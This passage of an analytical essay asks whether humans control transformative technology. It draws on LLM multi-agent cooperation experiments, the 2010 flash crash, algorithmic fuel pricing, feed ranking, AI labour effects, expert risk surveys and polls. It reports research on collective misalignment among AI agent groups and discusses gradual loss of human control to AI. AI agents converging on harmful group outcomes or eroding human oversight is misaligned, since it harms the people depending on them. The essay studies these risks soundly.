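Mixing models can also make cooperation fail. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, ran 3,950 games in which six players each started with 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ended below the target of 120, everyone risked losing whatever they had kept. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target in every game, nearly always by contributing exactly 2 each per round. When Qwen3-235B replaced one copy, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because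 Qwen usually contributed 2 for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. Groups that included Grok 4.20 usually succeeded because it contributed far more than its share.

Gemini, which had looked like a reliable cooperator, paid the same amount even when there was no risk and paying could not help anyone. People playing the original version of the game, by contrast, reached the target in half of the games when the risk of loss was 90 per cent and in none when it was 10 per cent. Results from AI groups therefore need separate support before anyone applies them to human societies.

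In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when users copy whoever earns most. Three models each wrote hundreds of strategies, some with instructions to be selfish and others with instructions to help the group. A simulated population of 512 users played three games with these strategies and tended to switch to the model and instructions of more successful users. The researchers scored total earnings from 0 per cent, the worst possible, to 100 per cent, the best.

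| Game | Score in groups of 4 | Score in groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for a shared benefit | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

Selfish strategies took over in all three games when groups were large. When groups were small, a few consisted entirely of cooperators and did so well that other users copied them, at least in the first and third games. The averages varied little across 100 runs, so the selfish outcome in large groups is bad but predictable, like that of the Magdeburg students. It also depends on users who care only about earnings and on agents that, unlike Ostrom's fishers, cannot communicate with or punish one another.

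### Predicting a group from its members

Asking a single AI agent what it prefers is not enough to forecast what a group of agents will do, so a developer who relies on this test could miss a harmful group outcome before release. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents repeatedly choose between two words, with points for matching. When the words were "her" and "his", four models had almost the same initial tendencies, yet populations of two of the models settled on "her" and populations of the other two on "his".

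Larger populations were usually more predictable. In small ones, a few lucky early matches could decide the winner. Above a certain size, the same word won every run in nearly all cases. That threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand. Flint and colleagues could forecast the winner after measuring how an agent responded to every possible history of recent matches. Predictable outcomes can still be harmful, however. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested groups of 20 to 500 agents and found that the majority's influence stayed strong or grew with group size, while the agents' own leanings mattered less.

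In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) forecast how political posts would spread among 1,000 agents. They asked a single agent hundreds of times whether it would share a post, varying how many accounts it followed and how many of those had shared it. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had, but when 20 of 100 had, it shared the post between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post. Forecasts that accounted for the number of contacts as well as the percentage who had shared closely matched the simulated networks, while forecasts that used only the percentage were often badly wrong, particularly in networks where a few agents had very many contacts.

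Baumann and Starnini point out that the good match was unsurprising, because their agents had no memory and responded only to what the researchers had measured. Real people remember, change their minds and respond to things nobody thought to measure.

Better predictions of individuals do not always give better predictions of the group. Suppose 50 of 100 agents will vote yes. If one method wrongly predicts yes for ten of the no voters and is right about everyone else, it forecasts 60 yes votes. Another method that is wrong about twenty agents, ten in each direction, forecasts exactly 50. Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, found a similar gap in 9,455 recorded runs of AI groups discussing various statements. Knowing the neighbours' opinions improved predictions of individual agents in all sixteen comparisons, but how much it helped predict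 the group's average depended on the questions and networks.

### From experiments to societies

The inequality of downloads in a single music world is an average over 48 songs, and it was predictable within every world. The rate of bubbles in the mixed AI market is a different kind of average, taken over 50 separate markets. Knowing that half of such markets have bubbles helps someone who runs many of them, but a trader in one market still doesn't know whether it will crash.

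A society has only one history, so it can rely only on averages across separate events within that history. If a new technology affects many towns or industries separately, good and bad surprises may partly cancel out, and a government can plan for the total without knowing the details. Surprises can't cancel out when everything depends on a single event, such as which political system first gains control of a powerful technology. Arthur's model and the mixed AI market are reasons to take this possibility seriously, but neither shows how common it is.

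The short duration of these experiments is a larger obstacle than their size. A music world lasted less than three months, and the Magdeburg students made one decision. Over decades, people can notice a bad result, argue about it and change the rules, but new inventions can also make old rules useless. No experiment here included either process or tested whether a bad result would last after people came to regret it. The simulation by Willis and colleagues came closest, with 2,000 rounds of copying, but its users could only compare results and copy one another, not agree on new rules.

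## Unplanned effects in markets, online platforms and AI in use

In the real world, regulators and companies can change the rules after a crash, unlike the traders in a simulated market, who cannot meet to do so. Automated systems have been trading shares, setting prices and ranking news for long enough that we can see how often regulators and companies change the rules.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

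Investors in American markets were already nervous about Greek government debt when share prices collapsed that afternoon. The two regulators that oversee these markets, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published their staff's findings that September. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary of the findings, which focuses on the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

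At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about twenty minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They avoid holding large amounts, so at 2:41 they started selling too. Trading volume rose, which made the fund's program sell faster. By the end of 2:44 the price had fallen by about 3 per cent.

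Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 the fast traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price dropped another 1.7 per cent in those seconds, and offers to buy fell to less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

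A second crisis then hit individual shares. Many firms' trading programs had stopped automatically because prices had moved so far, and staff needed time to check whether the data were wrong. Some sell orders had no real buyers and went through at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use. Shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Most prices were normal again by 3:00. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels.

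The fund's rule could cause its own selling to speed up. For every 100 contracts traded, the program would sell 9 more. If each of those 9 changed hands *m* times within a minute, they would create 9*m* contracts of new trading. When *m* is above about 11, that is more than the original 100, so the selling speeds up even without new trading from any other source. Fast traders can raise *m* by passing contracts back and forth, even if no one wants to own more or fewer of them.

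### The dispute over what caused it

In 2015 the US government also blamed Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London. Sarao had been placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel before anyone accepted them. This trick, called spoofing, makes other traders think that many people want to sell. The CFTC found that his orders had contributed to an extreme imbalance in the market. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), a judge gave him a year of home detention because he had helped the government catch other cheats.

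Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined order data timed to the millisecond and thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash. His orders were far from the current price, and order imbalances that far away had almost no relationship to later price changes. They added that even if his trading had set off the crash, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen that it would. Their simulation was consistent with the regulators' explanation that one badly timed sale in a nervous market caused the crash.

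They also noticed that reports of trades in a large index fund began arriving late at about the time the crash started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be marked as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the data, or the delay may only have been a symptom of frantic trading. The regulators did not think data delays were the main cause.

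Other researchers have looked at who stopped buying. Andrei Kirilenko and three co-authors report in LSE Business Review that the fast traders did not take on large holdings to absorb the selling and tended to sell just before prices fell. Menkveld (2017) emphasizes the withdrawal of traders who normally buy in one market and resell in another, which left a large seller able to reach only local buyers.

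These explanations are mostly compatible, and the dispute may never end, because nobody can rerun the day and outsiders cannot inspect the programs that were trading. Regulators introduced a circuit breaker despite the dispute. From June 2010, it paused trading in any S&P 500 share for five minutes if the price had moved by 10 per cent in the previous five, and in September they extended the rule to many more shares. The circuit breaker works the same way whether the cause is a fund trading clumsily, a spoofer or late data.

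It does not prevent every disturbance. INSEAD Knowledge mentions a flash crash in 2013, after hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and Kirilenko and his co-authors mention a similar disturbance in US government bonds in October 2014. Still, people clearly regained control in the 2010 crash. Nobody foresaw or chose it, but an exchange could stop it, and it was over within half an hour.

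### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Drivers would not notice a gradual rise in a petrol station's profit. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for such a rise in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017 and they could get detailed records of stations' prices throughout the day. They measured each station's margin, the difference between its price and the cost of its fuel.

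The researchers had no list of the stations that used the software, so they looked for stations whose pricing habits had changed abruptly, for example in how often they changed prices or how quickly they reacted to a rival. Most of these changes came around the time the software became widely available. That makes the method believable, although a new manager could also change a station's habits.

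Simply comparing stations that use the software with those that do not could mislead, because a station might buy it when its business is already improving. Assad and colleagues therefore relied on whether the chain's head office had adopted the software, since a head office is less likely to be reacting to conditions at one station. This removes the problem only if the head offices that adopted the software did not also make other changes that raised margins.

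Margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with competitors. Where two stations shared a market, margins rose only if both adopted it. In an earlier draft, Assad and colleagues (2020) put the increase at 9 per cent for stations with competitors and 28 per cent in two-station markets where both had the software. If the software had merely helped stations to judge demand, those without competitors should have gained as well. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, conclude that the software may have softened competition.

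An invented example shows how that could happen without an agreement. Two stations each sell 100 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents a litre, so each makes €10 an hour. If one cuts its price by 2 cents, it takes all the customers and makes €16 an hour until the other matches the cut. Both then make €8 an hour.

| Time the rival takes to match the cut | Gain before the rival matches it | Loss per hour afterwards | Time until the cut has cost more than it gained |
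|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | €60 | €2 | 30 hours after matching |
| 6 minutes | €0.60 | €2 | 18 minutes after matching |

Cutting the price against a slow rival is profitable unless the lower price lasts for more than a day. Against a fast rival, the cut becomes unprofitable almost immediately, so when both stations are fast, neither cuts. A station that is the only one with software can still profitably undercut its slower neighbour. This matches the pattern in the data, though it does not prove that the German software worked this way. Quick detection helped Ostrom's fishers keep to their rules, and it can also help sellers keep prices high.

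A 2016 article by Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke, which Clark and Ershov cite, had already discussed how pricing bots could form cartels. Station owners chose the software and had no reason to regret higher margins, while drivers had no say. Drivers therefore lost out through decisions that station owners made separately, but a government could have changed the result. Austria, for example, intervened in 2011 with a rule that let stations raise prices only once a day.

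### Social media feeds and political hostility

Social media companies rank posts to keep people reading, and many people suspect that this makes users more hostile to political opponents. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested this during the 2020 US election with the cooperation of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. They showed some consenting users the newest posts first and left others with the usual ranking.

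People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less abuse. After three months, their political attitudes, including their feelings about the other party, were not measurably different.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed the ranking more selectively. In the summer of 2024, they used their own software, without the company's help, to reorder the feeds of 1,256 American users of X (formerly Twitter). Users who saw fewer posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party felt about two points warmer towards that party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by a similar amount.

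The two results do not conflict. A chronological feed removes some hostile posts and adds others, so its effects may cancel out, while Piccardi and colleagues changed the ranking of only the posts they suspected of increasing hostility. Their experiment shows that ranking can affect hostility over a few days, but not how much hostility the ordinary ranking has caused.

Switching ranking off in an experiment also cannot undo the effects of years of exposure to it. A 2023 experiment with 4,965 American users of X addressed this by switching ranking on as well as off. People who moved from a chronological feed to a ranked one became more conservative in some political views, but those who moved the other way did not change back. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* reports that the effects persisted after people returned to a chronological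 feed. One reason is that the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they then saw in either feed. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the earlier Meta result did not settle whether ranking shapes what people think.

Slow effects are also hard to detect. If ranking raised hostility by half a point a year, it would add five points in ten years, more than twice the change that Piccardi and colleagues produced. But an experiment that removed ranking for three months would prevent only an eighth of a point, which few studies could distinguish from chance. Changing a few thousand feeds also can't reveal how ranking affects politicians and newspapers, because they write for a much larger audience whose feeds haven't changed.

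Nobody knows whether ranking has made whole societies more hostile. If it has, the harm is at least partly a choice, because the companies decide how to rank posts and can change it. But a company that gave everyone a chronological feed could lose users' attention to its rivals, since the people with such feeds spent less time on Facebook and Instagram.

### AI, jobs and labour's share of income

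*AI Is Changing the Relationship Between US Economic Growth and Employment*, a Chinese commentary by Yu (2026), reports that American employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026, when unemployment was 4.1 per cent. It also reports that employers announced about 617,000 layoffs in the first ten months of the year, 44 per cent fewer than in the same months of 2025. Employers gave AI as the reason for about 121,000 of these layoffs, nearly a fifth.

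An employer's explanation is weak evidence of the cause. Investors may prefer to hear about AI rather than falling sales. The count also misses people companies never hired.

In an analysis mostly completed in June 2026, economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, found that AI had only small and mixed effects on the labour market (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026). In October the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes (*Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, 2026).

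The signs are stronger among young workers. Yu describes a Stanford study from August which found that people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had done markedly worse than experienced workers. Comparing people in similar occupations rules out a slump that hurts everyone in them equally, but not one in which companies keep their staff and stop recruiting, since that would also hurt the young most. Research from the Cleveland Fed in November is ambiguous in the same way, because it attributed the relative rise in unemployment in exposed occupations mainly to people having more trouble finding new jobs.

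If AI is the cause, the companies face a problem much like that of the ten players deciding whether to adopt a harmful technology. Each company saves money by giving junior work to AI and hiring only experienced people. But people become experienced by doing junior work, so, as Yu points out, if every company does this, all of them will eventually run short of experienced staff.

Yu also warns that the American economy could run short of demand if the gains from AI go mostly to profits rather than pay. Labour's share of income would then fall, but a fall alone would not show what caused it.

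For example, AI could lower labour's share of national income without replacing a single worker. Suppose national income is 100, of which employees receive 50, and a boom in data centres then adds 2 to chip makers' profits. Labour's share falls from 50 to about 49 per cent, although nobody's pay has changed. This fall might reverse when the boom ends, while a fall caused by replacing workers probably would not.

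American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues think that most of the increase predates generative AI. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) describes a few industries that use AI heavily, where output per worker is climbing fast while payrolls shrink. AI replacing workers would produce this pattern, but so would dismissing workers who had little to do. If a company with 100 employees dismisses ten such workers, output per worker rises by 11 per cent with no help from AI.

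The effect of data centres on memory chip prices is easier to trace. Companies building data centres have bought so many chips that they have unintentionally raised prices and made other people's computers more expensive. Carollo and colleagues conclude that such increases in chip prices have been large enough to raise overall inflation.

None of this confirms gradual disempowerment, but low unemployment does not refute it either, because Kulveit and colleagues think wages could rise for a while before collapsing.

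### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, failures interrupted email, flights, payments and a classified government network. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report, list them:

| Date | What failed | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft's email and workplace tools | A hidden defect in a network fix the company had begun to install in the summer |
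| 13 November | The Federal Aviation Administration's network, grounding flights nationwide for over four hours | A malfunction |
| 16 November | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines' systems | None reported |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store and other services | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott's website and app | A technical problem |
| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance |

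The government and all five companies said there was no evidence that the failures were linked or that an attack had caused them. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its own failure. Hackers breached an unclassified CIA system in a separate incident.

Chance alone can produce seven failures in a week, even if they look like a pattern. If failures this large happened independently and averaged two a week, any given week would have about a 0.45 per cent chance of seven or more, and a year would have about a 21 per cent chance of including at least one such week. The true rate is unknown, and reporters look harder for outages once a few have made the news.

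AI is indirectly connected to one of them. In October, researchers using AI found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, and organisations hurried to install corrections, called patches. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had failed to restart after patching and that this had happened at the NSA. His account is the only direct evidence in the Associated Press report that patching caused one of the seven.

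The hurry is reasonable, because attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. Google reported in November that criminals were using AI to do this. Suppose that an outage costs a company $1 million and a break-in costs $10 million, and that a week of testing lowers the chance that a patch causes an outage from 10 per cent to 2. Testing then saves $80,000 on average. If the chance of a break-in during that week is 0.5 per cent, waiting costs $50,000 on average, so the company should test first. If AI raises the chance of a break-in to 2 per cent, waiting costs $200,000, so the company should install the patch immediately and accept the 10 per cent chance of an outage.

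Many companies could each sensibly make that decision and together cause far more outages than before. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, argues that the absence of an attack is the frightening part. This is fair in that there is no attacker to stop, but engineers could still find and repair each fault, and people had flights and email again within hours or days. A company can also reduce the damage by installing a patch on a few machines first, which takes less time than a full week of testing.

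### How visible the harm was

Most of these effects were unplanned, but none of the five cases passes all four tests.

| Case | Did people foresee the main effects? | Did anyone able to change course choose them? | Could a feasible actor have changed them? | Did they last after people regretted them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | No | No | Yes, exchanges and regulators | No |
| Petrol margins | Some economists did | Partly, as owners chose the software | Yes, governments | Unknown |
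| Social media ranking | Effects still in dispute | Companies chose the ranking | Yes, the companies | Unknown |
| AI and work | Many people did | Not as a whole | Probably, governments | Too early to tell |
| Outages | In general terms | No | Yes, each operator | No |

People corrected only the failures they could see. An exchange's computers detected the flash crash within minutes, and airlines know at once when their planes cannot take off. Economists needed several years of price records to find the change in petrol margins, and even then they had to guess which stations had the software. After more than a decade of ranked feeds, researchers still disagree about their effect on politics.

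Quick, obvious failures are therefore over-represented among the well-documented cases, and they are also the easiest to correct. The fear that nobody will control a transformative technology is mostly about slow changes, which are more like the petrol margins than the flash crash. People corrected the crash without agreeing on its cause, because everyone could see that a share in Accenture was worth more than a cent. They have no obvious reference point for how much of a nation's income should go to workers, or how hostile voters would have been without ranked feeds.

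## Forecasting records and surveys of experts and the public

People might be able to forecast gradual changes even though these are hard to notice. The accuracy of forecasts is distinct from agreement among experts, and both are distinct from deep uncertainty, in which the probabilities are unknown or disputed.

A forecaster who gives each of ten inventions a 30 per cent chance has judged the odds correctly if three arrive, even though the other seven don't. Disagreement among experts doesn't show that nobody knows the answer, since one of them may be right. Experts can also agree and be wrong, as Malthus, Ricardo and Marx were when they all expected wages to stay flat. Disagreement amounts to deep uncertainty if it persists after the experts have shared their evidence.

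### Scoring old technology forecasts

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, judged fewer than half of these forecasts to be good and timely, meaning that the innovation had arrived by 2000. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Kahn and Wiener were overconfident, because "very likely" innovations should arrive well over half of the time.

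Other forecasters have done better. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, scored predictions from the 1990s about the weapons of 2020 and judged them quite accurate. Armies take decades to develop major weapons, so some of the predicted weapons may already have been in design when the forecasts were made.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) looked at what successful forecasts had in common. Short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods such as extending a trend were best at predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots again did better than the rest, though the reason was not clear from the data. Forecasters were as likely to predict a date that was too late as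 one that was too early, so adding a few years to every forecast would not have made the dates more accurate.

These success rates are hard to interpret. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the earlier studies in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* and found that many of the old forecasts were vague, few came with probabilities, and nobody knew how well a simple rule of thumb would have done on the same questions. He then commissioned a new study. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) set out to check at least 400 forecasts, but Muehlhauser found its results hard to learn from for much the same reasons.

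Most of this scoring also concerns whether a technology arrived, and very little concerns its effects on society. Kahn and Wiener's list included two-way pocket phones, an impressive prediction for 1967, but it gave no indication of how such phones would affect friendship, newspapers or elections. A list also omits anything its writers never thought of, so its success rate measures the accuracy of the predictions they made but doesn't account for deep uncertainty.

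There is now some evidence that AI models can forecast social effects. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave AI models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies and asked the models to forecast the results. Across 3,068 forecasts for 39 papers, the models did much better than always guessing zero or always guessing the average effect in other papers. This is encouraging, but each study measured what one intervention did to a limited group of people, and there are no earlier AI revolutions from which to learn the usual effect.

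Vivalt adds that AI has been outperforming people at forecasting geopolitical events too. If AI continues to improve at this, it could prevent some failures of foresight, but it would not help in cases like overfishing, where the crews already know that fish stocks are falling.

### Forecasts of growth and work

Published estimates of how AI will affect the economy vary widely. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites one by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. Economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, put the figure at 0.4 to 1.3 points. They measure productivity differently from Acemoglu, but this explains little of the gap. Over ten years, the lowest of these figures would add 0.7 per cent to productivity and the highest about 14 per cent.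 Korinek has modelled an economy in which AI can do nearly all work, where productivity could grow by more than 18 per cent a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute income.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the spread of estimates largely to a disagreement over whether AI will be able to match people at most tasks, which AI researchers expect and most economists do not.

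Karger and colleagues tested this explanation between October 2025 and February 2026 by surveying 69 economists, 52 people who worked at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with outstanding records in forecasting contests, and 401 members of the American public. Everyone gave an overall forecast for the United States and another assuming rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Economists on average gave rapid progress a 14 per cent chance.

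| Group (median forecasts) | Yearly growth, 2045–49 | The same with rapid AI progress | Adults working or seeking work, 2050 | The same with rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI company and policy staff | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

About 62 per cent of American adults now work or look for work, and part of the expected fall in that share is due to an ageing population rather than AI. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly 10 million lost jobs to AI if it progresses rapidly. No group's median forecast was close to the economic growth of 30 per cent a year that some writers have discussed. Economists mostly explained their caution by pointing to the slow spread of electricity, cars and personal computers.

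The medians are close together, but the forecasts are very uncertain. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress, the probability that fewer than 45 per cent of adults would be working or looking for work was about one in seven. That would take tens of millions of people out of the labour force.

Karger and colleagues also found that the economists disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would come. Suppose two economists agree that rapid progress would add 1 point to yearly growth, but one gives it a 7 per cent chance and the other 20 per cent. Their overall forecasts differ by only 0.13 points. If they both give it a 14 per cent chance, but one thinks it would add nothing and the other 5 points, their forecasts differ by 0.7 points. If the finding holds more widely, watching AI improve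 won't settle the disagreement, and the reviews of old forecasts tested only whether a technology arrives, which is the easier half of the problem.

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but most did not take part in the survey, which needed about eight hours, leaving a relatively small panel. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and Karger and colleagues partly corrected for this by weighting the answers. All the forecasts predate the AI models released since February 2026.

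Official forecasters expect little change in the near term. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) predicted that the American economy would grow by 2.3 per cent in both 2026 and 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). The IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, said that AI would over time affect around 40 per cent of the world's jobs, which it might improve, downgrade or eliminate. That figure includes nurses whom AI helps as well as clerks whom it replaces, so it is not a forecast of unemployment.

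People could also lose influence over an economy growing at any of these rates. Labour's share of income is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues worry about. The economists expected it to fall from about 55 per cent to 50 per cent by 2050. With rapid progress, they expected it to fall to 45 per cent, and the AI company and policy staff expected 40 per cent.

People can agree on forecasts and still disagree about what to do. Economists and the public gave fairly similar forecasts, but 57 per cent of the public wanted the government to guarantee everyone a job, compared with 14 per cent of the economists.

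### Disagreement about how fast AI is improving

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes it as plausible that by 2030 AI progress could slow or level off, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. The experts cannot say with any confidence which of these is most likely.

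Leading laboratories have given different answers on whether AI already speeds up AI research. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. In October, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of its code changes.

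Both companies could be right, because a laboratory can hand over many tasks without moving much faster. If AI took over 46 per cent of all the work and did it instantly, the other 54 per cent would take as long as before, so research would go 1/0.54, or about 1.85, times as fast. The real gain would be smaller, because tasks of two to four hours are only part of research, people have to check the results, and experiments have to wait for computers.

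Google DeepMind's own statements are harder to reconcile. In an interview that The News International reported in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in its recent gains. He may have been using a looser standard than the one in the October report. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the companies hold the records and choose which measures to publish. A government that planned to act once AI research began to accelerate would have trouble telling when that had happened.

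### What experts on AI risk expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge 24 risks over the following five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons, and then answer again. The three rounds were in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Each expert spread 100 points of probability over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

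"Competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race one another and release unsafe systems, shared the highest average severity, 3.49. The experts gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks. With practical, affordable measures, the chance fell to about 7 per cent. This was one of the largest falls for any risk, so the experts thought people could influence racing.

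"Loss of human agency" meant people delegating key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that reduce human control. It was not among the five most severe risks, so its average was at most 3.44, the average for the fifth. The experts put its chance of causing a catastrophe at between 5 and 10 per cent if practical measures are taken.

This ranking is weak evidence against gradual disempowerment. Five years is a short time for a gradual process, and a scale based on deaths, money and damaged institutions has no obvious way to rate a society that is rich and peaceful but no longer in charge of itself. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture a catastrophe caused by a weapon than one caused by slow social change.

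The probabilities may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues invited people from their own database, asked participants to suggest colleagues, and let others volunteer. Participants needed two years of relevant work or three substantial publications, and they rated only the risks they claimed to know about. Only 68 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics, compared with 127 in loss of human agency. People who choose to work on a danger probably worry about it more than most people do. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

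After three rounds of discussion, the experts still differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks without historical precedent. They also disagreed about who should be responsible for some risks. Saeri and colleagues regard this second disagreement as mostly about values and think more data could not settle it. Disagreement that remains after experts have read one another's reasons is closer to deep uncertainty than a poor forecasting record is.

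### What the public wants

In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 American adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8 per cent said too slowly. Those who said "too fast" included 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

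More than one poll found this result. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63 per cent for February, and YouGov (2026) found 71 per cent in May.

AI development has nevertheless continued rapidly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. President Trump has resisted because he fears China would gain an advantage.

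What most Americans say they want differs from what is happening, but this gap does not prove that no one is in control. If the president could slow AI development and decides not to, he has chosen the present course, and the complaint should be that he is using his control badly or undemocratically. A match between opinion and events would not prove that people were in control either, since they might just have been lucky.

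People's opinions about the speed of AI are also weak evidence of what they would give up to change it. In the same AP-NORC poll, about half of adults said that promoting technological innovation should be a high priority for the government. At least some of them must be among the 64 per cent who said that AI was moving too fast, because the two shares add up to more than 100 per cent. If they had to choose between promoting innovation and slowing AI, they might accept the speed.

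People can also share an aim without agreeing on who should pursue it. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, eight in ten American voters wanted a careful approach to AI, but 28 per cent thought the technology industry should oversee it, 26 per cent chose state governments and 24 per cent chose Congress. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, so they had no obvious way to vote for what they wanted. This is some evidence of poor coordination among voters, though a government could still act before they agree.

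It would be better evidence that no one is in control if the people able to slow AI down wanted to, and kept going only because their rivals might not stop. The statements by company leaders and the president fit that description. But a company can call for regulation without giving up much, and a president may have other reasons to favour a growing industry. Their response to a proposed agreement that also bound their rivals, with inspections good enough to catch cheating, would be stronger evidence of their motives.

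## How the concern differs from general technological pessimism

People who worry that nobody controls a technology often hear that they simply oppose technology. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner recalls suggesting to engineers and managers that the United States could organise television without relying on national networks owned by corporations. A common reply to such ideas was that he wanted to stop progress and send everyone back to the Middle Ages.

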